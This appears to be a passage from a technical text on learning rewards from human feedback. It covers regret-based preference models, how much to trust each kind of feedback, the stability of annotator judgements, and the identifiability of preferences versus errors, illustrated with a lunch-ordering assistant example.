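Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected reward from situation $s_t$ onwards, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the highest expected reward if the system first takes action $a_t$. The probability of preferring $\xi_1$ to $\xi_2$ becomes $\sigma(\text{regret}(\xi_2) - \text{regret}(\xi_1))$.

Suppose one clip shows a courier carrying the lunch two blocks towards the office, and another shows the courier carrying it two blocks away. Each block costs 1, so both clips have a total reward of −2, and the total-reward model predicts that people will prefer each clip 50% of the time. Walking towards the office has no regret. Each block in the wrong direction has a regret of 2, one for the block itself and one for walking back, so the second clip has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time,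 which seems much more realistic.

For a single choice of lunch, the two models agree because the best available lunch is the same whichever option the person picks, so its value cancels out.

Knox and colleagues tested the regret and total-reward models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rules of a game about a delivery van. On preferences held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Both models led to near-optimal driving when there was plenty of data, and the regret model did so more often when data was scarce.

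The theoretical case for regret is stronger. Suppose the reward for each of the courier's steps changes from −1 to +1. This raises the total for all clips of the same length by the same amount, so the total-reward model predicts the same preferences between them. But the best behaviour is now to keep walking and never deliver the lunch. Under the total-reward model, no number of comparisons between equally long clips can distinguish the two reward functions. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the regret model always recovers a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

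That proof assumes that people judge by regret, which requires them to recognise good behaviour when they see it. The regret model also takes more computation, because the best achievable reward differs for each candidate reward function. However, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that if people do judge by regret, a system built on the simpler total-reward model learns how good each action is compared with the best one and treats that as the reward.

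The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even if the ticket wins. Someone who judges outcomes will prefer the clip with the winning ticket, while someone who judges decisions won't.

People can learn to judge in either way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested showing people the total reward or regret of each clip, training them to use one of the models, and changing only the wording of the question. Both showing the numbers and training people brought answers close to the intended model. New wording had significant effects only for some models and settings. When people had to apply the training in a new domain, their answers didn't conform to one of the models, possibly because the task was too tiring.

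The feedback model should therefore include the wording of the question. The same person can answer "Which clip turned out better?" and "Which courier made better decisions?" differently, and if the dataset doesn't record the question, the difference looks like noise.

### How much to trust each answer

The formula depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the reward, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ changes nothing. A designer can therefore set one $\beta$ to 1 and measure the others against it. Differences between them matter a great deal when the assistant combines evidence. Jeon and colleagues do this by multiplying the likelihoods, with a separate $\beta_i$ for each piece of feedback:

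$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C_i}\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\big)}$$

Suppose the person carefully picks salad from a menu, with a $\beta$ of 1, and later taps "pizza" on a phone notification while talking to someone, with a $\beta$ of 0.2. Together, the two choices raise the belief in "healthy" to 71%. If the assistant gives both a $\beta$ of 1, the belief falls to 35%, because the careless tap then outweighs the careful choice.

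Reliability can also vary between people and between questions. Someone may find it easy to compare two lunches but hard to compare two insurance policies. Giving every person and question its own $\beta$ is risky, though, because the model could then attribute any surprising answer to carelessness. It is safer to use repeated answers to estimate one $\beta$ for each group of similar people or questions.

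Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that, once the reward function is known, each piece of feedback is independent of the rest. Five pizza orders during the week when the salad bar is closed break this assumption because they share a cause.

### Words and silence

For language, the choice set is everything the person might have said, and each message stands for the behaviours that fit it. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person tells a robot not to go into the water. Standing still would obey the instruction, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The recipe captures this inference because it compares the message with the others the person could have chosen.

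Suppose the person can say "salad", "pizza" or "either is fine", and "either is fine" gives an even chance of each lunch. A healthy type would say "either is fine" 24% of the time and a quick type 31% of the time, because a healthy type has more to lose from the wrong lunch. Hearing it therefore lowers the belief in "healthy" slightly, to 44%, even though its literal meaning gives no information about the person's type. In a real conversation nobody can list every possible sentence, so the designer has to choose a manageable set of alternatives, and the result depends on that set.

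Silence works in the same way. Suppose the assistant puts pizza in the basket and gives the person five minutes to cancel, and going without lunch is worth −1 to both types. A healthy type lets the order through 73% of the time and a quick type 88% of the time, so silence lowers the belief in "healthy" to 45%. If there is only an even chance that the person saw the notification, the belief should fall only to 48%, because someone who never saw it would stay silent whatever their type.

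A person's choice of which kind of feedback to give, which Jeon and colleagues call the *meta-choice*, is also informative. If the person cancels the pizza when cancelling was the only way to object, the belief in "healthy" rises to 69%. If they could also have swapped it for salad, the belief falls to 32%, because a healthy type would probably have made the swap.

Even the state of a room can count as feedback. If a carpet lies on the shortest route across a room and has no footprints, people have probably been avoiding it, and a robot should too.

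### Which kinds of feedback teach the most

A designer who can ask for several kinds of feedback needs to know which ones are worth the effort. In simulations across eight grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were better later for settling the details.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that people never make mistakes, so each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions. A demonstration rules out many at once, because it shows that one behaviour is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With five pieces of feedback in one small grid world, demonstrations left the fewest possible reward functions, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With 15 to 20 pieces,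 comparisons did nearly as well as demonstrations.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out the most possibilities. They can rank any two behaviours, including two bad ones, whereas a demonstration only shows which behaviour is best. Emergency stops rule out the fewest in both cases, since they only compare stopping with continuing on the same path.

More feedback doesn't always help. If the healthy lunches on a menu are also the cheapest, no number of orders from that menu can show whether someone cares about health or price. To find out, the assistant needs a menu where the healthy lunches cost more. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this result and use it to design a teaching method that first picks the most informative environments and then picks feedback within them.

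They tested the method on two kinds of grid world, with 50 environments of each kind, ten of them held out, and repeated everything ten times. In the simpler kind, the learned rewards led to perfect behaviour in the held-out environments with every type of feedback. In the other kind, which contained lava, behaviour was nearly perfect. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random did worse throughout. The method also needed fewer environments than random selection, averaging 4.9 rather than 6.2 for demonstrations and 8.9 rather than 11.0 for emergency stops.

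When examples were selected at random in the lava worlds, stops did better than comparisons. People stop a robot just before it reaches lava, when their feedback is most useful, while two random paths often don't differ in how much lava they cross. So the ranking depends on which examples people see as well as on the type of feedback. The method picks its examples using the true reward function, so these results show what an ideal teacher could achieve. Larian and colleagues leave noisy feedback from real people to future work.

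Metz and colleagues did include noise. They simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. Four of the types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two descriptions. Each dataset had 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups, and they repeated the process with five datasets. They trained a reward model on each type of feedback, then trained an agent on each reward model.

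Without noise, the two kinds of description generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons, the standard choice for RLHF, had no general advantage. However, the experiment favoured descriptions because they scored individual steps, while ratings and comparisons covered whole clips. Descriptions are also hard to collect from real people, who would have to judge thousands of abstract groups of situations.

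Descriptions gained a larger lead as noise increased, because the reward models trained on them stayed more stable while those trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. Demonstrations produced rewards that matched the true one less closely to begin with, but noise affected them less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. With small datasets, comparisons still worked relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse.

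Combining all six types by averaging their reward models gave mixed results. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single type. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single type. Earlier trials in HalfCheetah suggest that including a weak type makes the average worse. Corrections were the weakest type there, and adding them made combinations worse, while every pair without them beat both of its members. An average gives a poor source as much weight as a good one, whereas a likelihood with a suitable $\beta$ would give it less. Metz and colleagues also tried weighting each model by its own confidence, but this didn't fix the problem, possibly because the confidence estimates were poor.

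### Signs of a bad feedback model

The most direct way to test the model is to have it predict choices it hasn't learned from. After the person picks salad once, the assistant with a $\beta$ of 1 should give a 74% chance that they pick it again. If people in this position pick salad only 60% of the time, the model is poorly calibrated, and its $\beta$ is probably too high.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be miscalibrated for every person, as in the office with a mix of healthy and quick types. A designer should therefore check calibration separately for each person with enough data, and for each type of question and feedback.

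Disagreement between kinds of feedback is another warning. If someone's comparisons point firmly to a healthy type and their corrections point firmly to a quick type, at least one of the likelihoods is probably wrong. It is also a warning if a belief approaches certainty while the predictions based on it stay poor. An estimated $\beta$ near zero can mean that people choose carelessly, or that they care about something the reward function leaves out.

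A system that predicts people's choices well may still behave badly. A reward for keeping a courier walking can fit the same comparisons as a reward for delivering lunch, and a model that predicts choices perfectly can still mistake a person's errors for their goals. Metz and colleagues found that the match between learned and true rewards was a weak guide to how well the final agent performed. The agent did poorly in one task despite a close match, and almost as well as an expert in another despite a loose one. A designer therefore also has to check how the system acts on the learned reward, preferably with a set of options it has never seen.

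## Checking whether a judgement expresses a stable preference

All of these feedback models assume that the person has a preference for the feedback to reveal. But someone who doesn't care what they eat will still tap a button if the screen offers only "salad" and "pizza". If they tap "salad", the assistant will record the same label as it would for someone who always orders salad, so it can't tell the two people apart from a single label.

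### Why a label may carry little preference

Ghafouri and colleagues describe three ways a judgement can fail to express a stable preference. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view and answers only because the task requires it. A *constructed preference* is a judgement a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change with the wording of the question. A *measurement artefact* comes from the task itself, for example when people misread the instructions.

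The classic evidence for non-attitudes comes from political surveys. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, when coin flips would have produced 10 in 20. Changes of mind don't explain this well. They would add up over time, so people's second answers should have predicted their third answers better than their first answers did, but both predicted them equally well. Converse proposed that some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether private business should handle things like housing and electricity, on which less than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion.

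Other researchers reanalysed the same data and concluded that people had stable attitudes which the questions measured badly. In *Nonattitudes*, Smith (1981) reviews this dispute and finds good evidence that some people do answer without a view. In one survey, 33% of people took sides on a law that didn't exist. But many such answers aren't random. When a survey asked about the Monetary Control Act, an obscure law on bank regulation, many people apparently guessed from its name that it would curb inflation, and so supported it. They might well make the same guess next time, so giving the same answer twice doesn't prove that someone has a view about the law itself.

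The best-known evidence for constructed preferences is a gambling experiment that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971. People often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Random error around a single reward function doesn't easily explain this pattern, because the reversals mostly go in one direction.

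People also don't always know what influenced their answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and some confidently explained a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

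### Swapped choices in chatbot comparisons

Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of comparison developers use for RLHF. Each of 50 online workers compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the other answer instead. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

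One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

Some of the 91% of choices may still have had a preference behind them. The page showed only one answer, without a label, so noticing the swap depended on memory. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification fitted the person's original choice, which suggests that they still remembered something of their judgement. Another 42 justifications fitted the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to fit either. The experiment still shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a label is sound.

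Wu also measured how much wrong labels harm reward models by training them on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons with some of the labels randomly flipped. The *reward margin* is the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. For a model with 86 million parameters, the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for one with 2 billion, at 32.6%. The smaller model's accuracy on the original test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by only 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

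The lunch example shows why the two measures differ. A healthy type picks salad 88% of the time. If 16.3% of the labels flip, the recorded share falls to 76%, and the fitted gap between the two lunches falls from 2 to about 1.1. Salad still ranks first, so a test that only checks the ranking doesn't detect the error. But the size of the gap matters in the third step of RLHF, where halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the original model.

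Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins did far more damage than flipping the 30% with the largest. This is worrying because people are probably least reliable on close pairs. However, someone who is unsure picks the "wrong" answer only about half the time, while Wu flipped every pair in the small-margin group. None of the flipped labels came from the 50 participants, so we can't tell from the study how many labels in a real dataset are unstable.

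### Inconsistent ratings in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in ratings that people had already given. In the PRISM dataset, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

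These figures don't show how often people change their answer to the same question. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies. In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, and all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful person should have scored them differently. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, the two scores were more than 15 points apart in 29% of the observations and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

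The result also depends on which pairs are included. In the same paper, a broader search of PRISM with the same similarity threshold gives a rate of 55%.

The clearest cases are the 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a real but unsettled preference. They based this partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, which helps explain why they classed every greeting as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

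They found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they compared how much each person's scores varied across prompts on the same theme with how much a random selection of that person's scores varied. They then simulated panels of five people and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

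This measure can confuse instability with careful judgement. Someone who gives 95 to every prompt about child safety counts as more consistent than someone who separates mild prompts from severe ones. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. In an appendix analysis, the verdicts on 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The verdicts therefore depend on who is on the panel, but this doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

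### The same comparison three days later

A cleaner test is to repeat the same comparison. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair used stored information about the person and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

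| First answer | Same side three days later | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Three days is short enough that real changes in preference probably explain little of this. But the sample is small, so the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points either way, and wider if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The scale may also exaggerate the difference, because a repeat answer of "about the same" counts as disagreement and is only one step from "slightly better".

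Some judgements are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again much later, in the opposite order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This test is more lenient than asking whether people pick the same side, but similarity may also be easier to judge because people don't have to weigh one good thing against another.

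### What retesting cannot tell

Suppose the assistant asks someone many questions about lunch, each of them twice, and 68% of the answers match. Suppose also that the person's favourite option is listed first as often as second. At least two explanations fit this match rate.

The person could have *noisy favourites*, where they have a favourite answer to every question but pick it only 80% of the time. Two answers to the same question then match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Or they could have *fixed answers and coin flips*, as in Converse's model, where they always give the same answer to 36% of the questions and answer the other 64% at random. The two answers then match with probability $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$.

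The designer should treat these two people differently. If a person has noisy favourites, asking each question five times and taking the majority answer finds the favourite 94% of the time. If a person mixes fixed answers with coin flips, most questions have no favourite to find. Keeping only the questions with matching answers also works well for noisy favourites, because the matching answer is the favourite 94% of the time. But with fixed answers and coin flips, 47% of the questions kept are coin flips that happened to match.

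The explanation also affects how good a reward model could become. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which the paper compares with the 73.9% retest agreement. If strong preferences are a mix of fixed answers and coin flips, then 73.9% is the best any model could do, and this one has almost reached it. If they are noisy favourites, the same agreement means people pick their favourite about 85% of the time, so a model could predict up to about 85% of strong preferences.

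Asking a third time helps to tell the explanations apart only if most of the favourites are on the same side. If $p$ is the probability of picking the first option on a given question, two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and three answers are not all the same with probability $3p(1-p)$. The second probability is always one and a half times the first, so under both explanations 52% of the questions should get three identical answers. The explanations can differ only in which option gets two of the three answers when the answers are split. For example, if someone has a noisy preference for salad on every question, two salads and a pizza will be four times as common as two pizzas and a salad, while coin flips would produce both equally often.

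A fourth answer does distinguish them, because the probability of an even split is $6p^2(1-p)^2$, which is not a fixed multiple of the earlier figures.

| Four answers to one question | Noisy favourites | Fixed answers and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| Three to one | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Two to two | 15.4% | 24.0% |

With 75 questions and four answers to each, the data would typically favour the correct explanation by about 17 to 1. This assumes that people don't remember their earlier answers, which is harder to ensure each time a question is repeated.

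Recording how strong the person says each preference is, or how long they take to answer, can reduce the number of repeats needed. If every question has an 80–20 favourite, repeated answers should agree about 68% of the time in any subset. If the person is choosing at random on some questions, a good marker of those questions would split the data into one group with nearly perfect agreement and another with about 50%. The agreement rates of 74% and 59% in the memory study fit neither pattern, although stated strength may just be a poor marker.

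A reproducible average doesn't show whether individual judgements express stable preferences, because averages over enough answers will be reproducible either way. For example, *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly divides its data into random halves and gets nearly the same overall preferences from each, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1.

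For noisy favourites, the Bradley–Terry model is already suitable. An 80% chance of picking the favourite corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. For fixed answers and coin flips, the designer can add a probability $\varepsilon$ that the person has no preference on a question. The likelihood of $n$ answers to that question is then

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid r) = (1-\varepsilon)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r) + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

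The first term is the ordinary model, and the second models the answers as a run of coin flips. A person with no preference on a question flips a coin every time they see it, whereas Christiano and colleagues' 10% allowance for random answers applies to each answer separately. Suppose someone picks salad over pizza four times in a row. The ordinary model raises the assistant's belief in "healthy" from 50% to 99%, but with $\varepsilon$ at 0.64 the belief rises only to 86%.

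### A checking procedure

The cheapest check is to repeat some questions. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably with the repeat in a different session. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this is too few to measure one person's consistency precisely. Someone whose true agreement rate is 68% could easily score from 50% to 85% on 20 repeats. Pooling the repeats by type of question, and asking a smaller sample of questions four times, is safer.

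Next, the designer should vary the wording of the question and the order of the options. The new wording must keep the meaning. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are different questions, so someone with stable preferences could answer them differently. Swapping the left and right options is easy and shows whether people favour one side.

People also need a way to say that they have no preference. Smith reports that offering "don't know" as an explicit option typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. But in two American election surveys, between a third and two fifths of the people who didn't take a side had an opinion but were torn between the sides. Separate buttons for "equally good", "can't decide" and "no opinion" would distinguish these cases.

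The form should also record how strong a preference is. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested six designs with 360 people in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They recommend letting people rank several options at once, with ties allowed, and space the options to show how strongly they prefer one to another. The learning algorithm has to use this information too. Of nine algorithms they list for learning from such feedback, only one models ties, and none models a missing preference.

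The right treatment then depends on the pattern in the answers:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer across time, wording and order | A stable preference, or a stable misunderstanding | Use the ordinary likelihood, and ask some people how they understood the question |
| Different answers to the identical question | A weak preference or none | Use a lower $\beta$ for weak preferences, and the coin-flip term where there may be none |
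| Answers that change with the wording | A constructed preference | Include the wording in the feedback model, or ask about each consideration separately |
| Answers that follow position, or high scores for obvious failures | A measurement artefact | Fix the task, balance the order, and exclude the affected answers |
| "Equally good" | A small difference in reward | Keep it as evidence that the gap is near zero |
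| "No opinion" | A non-attitude | Leave the belief about the reward unchanged |

Asking people to repeat their judgements cannot reveal the "stable misunderstanding" in the first row. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can judge consistently even though they are answering different questions.

Excluding people entirely should be a last resort. The same person can have firm views about privacy and none about reactor controls. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. If less consistent people also tend to be more permissive, as in PluriHarms, removing them changes both how noisy the data is and whose standards the system learns.

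### Do random utility models already cover this?

A defender of the standard approach can reply that random utility models already allow for inconsistent answers. If someone picks salad 75% of the time, the model infers a modest preference for salad, and an assistant that acts on it will usually please them. It doesn't matter whether the person retrieved the preference from memory or constructed it at the counter. More elaborate versions can also use a different noise level for each person and each question.

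Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a 75% choice rate can reflect a real but weak preference, and that training on it is often reasonable. But they object that the standard model treats two other cases the same way. One is variation that depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. If 75% of people pick salad only because it is on the left, the model learns a preference for salad that would disappear if the options swapped places.

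The other case is the non-attitude, where a person has no view and picks an answer at random. The model can't distinguish this person from one who finds the two answers equally good. That may be harmless when the choice is what to order for lunch, since either order will do. It matters more when someone without technical knowledge has to judge which of two requests about a reactor is more dangerous. If such people split evenly, the model would rate the requests as equally dangerous, even though their answers contain no information about the danger.

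A designer can account for these effects within a random utility model by adding terms for position and wording, and a probability that the person has no view. But most preference datasets contain only one answer per person per pair, in one wording and one order, which is not enough to estimate those terms.

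## Separating what people want from what they believe and how they err

Someone who orders salad every day may not want salad. They might want a quick lunch and wrongly believe that salad arrives first. Asking them repeatedly what they'd like to order wouldn't reveal this, because the mistaken belief would produce the same answer every time.

Feedback depends on what a person wants, what they believe, and how well they choose given both. The assistant sees only the feedback, and different combinations of these can lead to exactly the same feedback. Economists call this an *identification problem*. Unlike noise, it doesn't go away with more data.

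### Four people who order the same lunch

The healthy type in the lunch example picks salad 88% of the time. So do three other people:

| Person | Reward for salad minus reward for pizza | $\beta$ | Chance of picking salad | Better lunch for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy type | 2 | 1 | 88% | Salad |
| Cares twice as much, but chooses half as reliably | 4 | 0.5 | 88% | Salad |
| Likes pizza more, but tends to pick what they like less | −2 | −1 | 88% | Pizza |
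| Quick type who chooses carefully, but thinks salad arrives first | −1 | 2 | 88% | Pizza |

Reversing the signs of both the reward gap and $\beta$ leaves their product at 2, as does doubling the gap and halving $\beta$, so the probability stays the same. The mistaken quick type expects salad to be worth 1 more than pizza, so they also pick salad with that probability, $\sigma(2 \times 1)$.

Doubling the rewards is harmless if the assistant knows the person's type, since the best lunch stays the same, but it can matter when the assistant is unsure. In the earlier example, with a 60% chance that the person was a quick type, salad was the better order, worth 0.8 on average against 0.6 for pizza. If the quick type's rewards are twice as large and their $\beta$ half as large, their choices look the same, but pizza is worth 1.2 on average and becomes the better order.

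Reversing the signs is much worse, because an assistant that gets them wrong will order the lunch the person likes less. Hardly anyone would take this explanation seriously, but the orders don't rule it out.

### Why choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour isn't enough to separate what they want from how they err. Scientists often choose this way when several explanations fit the same data.

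Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, and their behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the assistant knows $\pi$ completely, so it can predict every choice.

Even then, every reward function is consistent with $\pi$, because some planner ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ anyway. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

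Simplicity seems like the obvious way out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Take a person who orders salad from Monday to Thursday and pizza on Friday. Here are three absurd explanations:

- They want nothing, and would order this way whatever they wanted.
- They want only to place exactly these orders, and always succeed.
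- They want only to avoid these orders, and always fail.

Each absurd explanation can be written as a description of the person's behaviour plus a few lines of code. The true explanation can't be much shorter, because running the true planner on the true reward function reproduces the behaviour, so a program for the true explanation needs only a little more code to become a program for the behaviour. The absurd explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

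The same reasoning applies to reversed signs. For any pair $(p, R)$, the pair $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour, where $-p$ is a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then plans as $p$ would. Adding two minus signs takes hardly any code, so the two pairs are about equally simple, even though they attribute opposite goals to the person.

These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short, since someone could design a language that gives any chosen explanation the shortest code. Explanations that are "about equally simple" can also differ by a few bits. If a prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, an explanation that is ten bits shorter than another gets about 1,000 times the weight. The argument doesn't show which explanation would be shorter, so the choice of programming language could determine whether we infer that someone likes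 salad.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their main evidence is that an account of human error has to contain a lot of information. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both within and between cultures, about what counts as an error. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

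### Adding an assumption

The argument only shows that behaviour and simplicity aren't enough by themselves. A designer can add something else.

A designer could study people's errors in tasks where the designer already knows their goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. The researchers took that goal as given, so they could infer what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. An assistant could similarly ask the person to pick the healthiest lunch for a colleague. If they pick salad, they probably don't tend to choose the worse option.

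This assumes that people make the same errors in both tasks, but someone who chooses carefully for a colleague might be careless about their own lunch. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested learning the errors and the rewards in separate steps. They concluded that the approach has significant practical challenges, as Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

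Another option is to assume that people are roughly rational. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive already excludes the person who tends to pick what they like less, but not the quick type who thinks salad arrives first, because that person's error is systematic and the formula allows only for random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a more flexible method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic errors.

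Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*. These cover which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they can't be learned from observation alone. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

It seems best to state normative assumptions openly. For example, a designer could count a lunch order as a mistake if the person says after lunch that they regret it. Other people can then object to that rule. Setting $\beta$ to 1 for everybody is also a normative assumption, but it is much harder to notice.

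### Which ambiguities are harmless

Even if the designer knows exactly how people choose, more than one reward function usually fits their choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what remains ambiguous for several kinds of feedback even with unlimited data. They treat an ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the task at hand, such as the same best policy.

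Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number passes this test for a single person. So does *potential shaping*, which changes the reward for going from situation $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives each situation a number, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose there is no discounting, and $R'$ adds a point for each block a courier moves towards the office and subtracts one for each block away from it. Walking back and forth adds nothing overall, and every route from the café to the office gets the same total bonus, so the best route doesn't change.

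If someone's behaviour follows the usual exponential formula, the only ambiguities it leaves about their preferences are ones that don't affect the best policy in the same environment. Comparisons made without any mistakes can leave ambiguities that do affect it. Suppose the healthy type always picks soup over salad and salad over pizza. The assistant learns the order but not the size of the gaps, so it can't choose between salad and a café that sends soup 60% of the time and pizza otherwise. If soup, salad and pizza are worth 4, 2 and 0, the café is worth 2.4 and beats salad. If salad is worth 3 instead, the order is the same but salad beats the café. Occasional mistakes reveal the gaps, because people make more of them when two options are close in value, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula.

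A harmless ambiguity can also start to matter when the environment changes. Suppose a café sends crisp and wilted salads equally often, and the person's orders show that its salad is worth 2 on average. Each kind could be worth 2, or a crisp salad could be worth 4 and a wilted one nothing. The difference doesn't affect the best order until the café changes supplier and sends only wilted salads. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on an action's outcome, and the odds of each outcome change, the old data may put no limit on what the action is worth.

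Observing the same person in different conditions helps. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. But the proof assumes a known choice rule, and no number of environments removes the ambiguity between goals and errors that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautiously concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even though comparisons only partly identify the reward. Comparisons also provide this partial information only for the kinds of answers in the data.

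### When the model of people is slightly wrong

The results so far assume that the designer has the right model of how people choose. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very mild error in this model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

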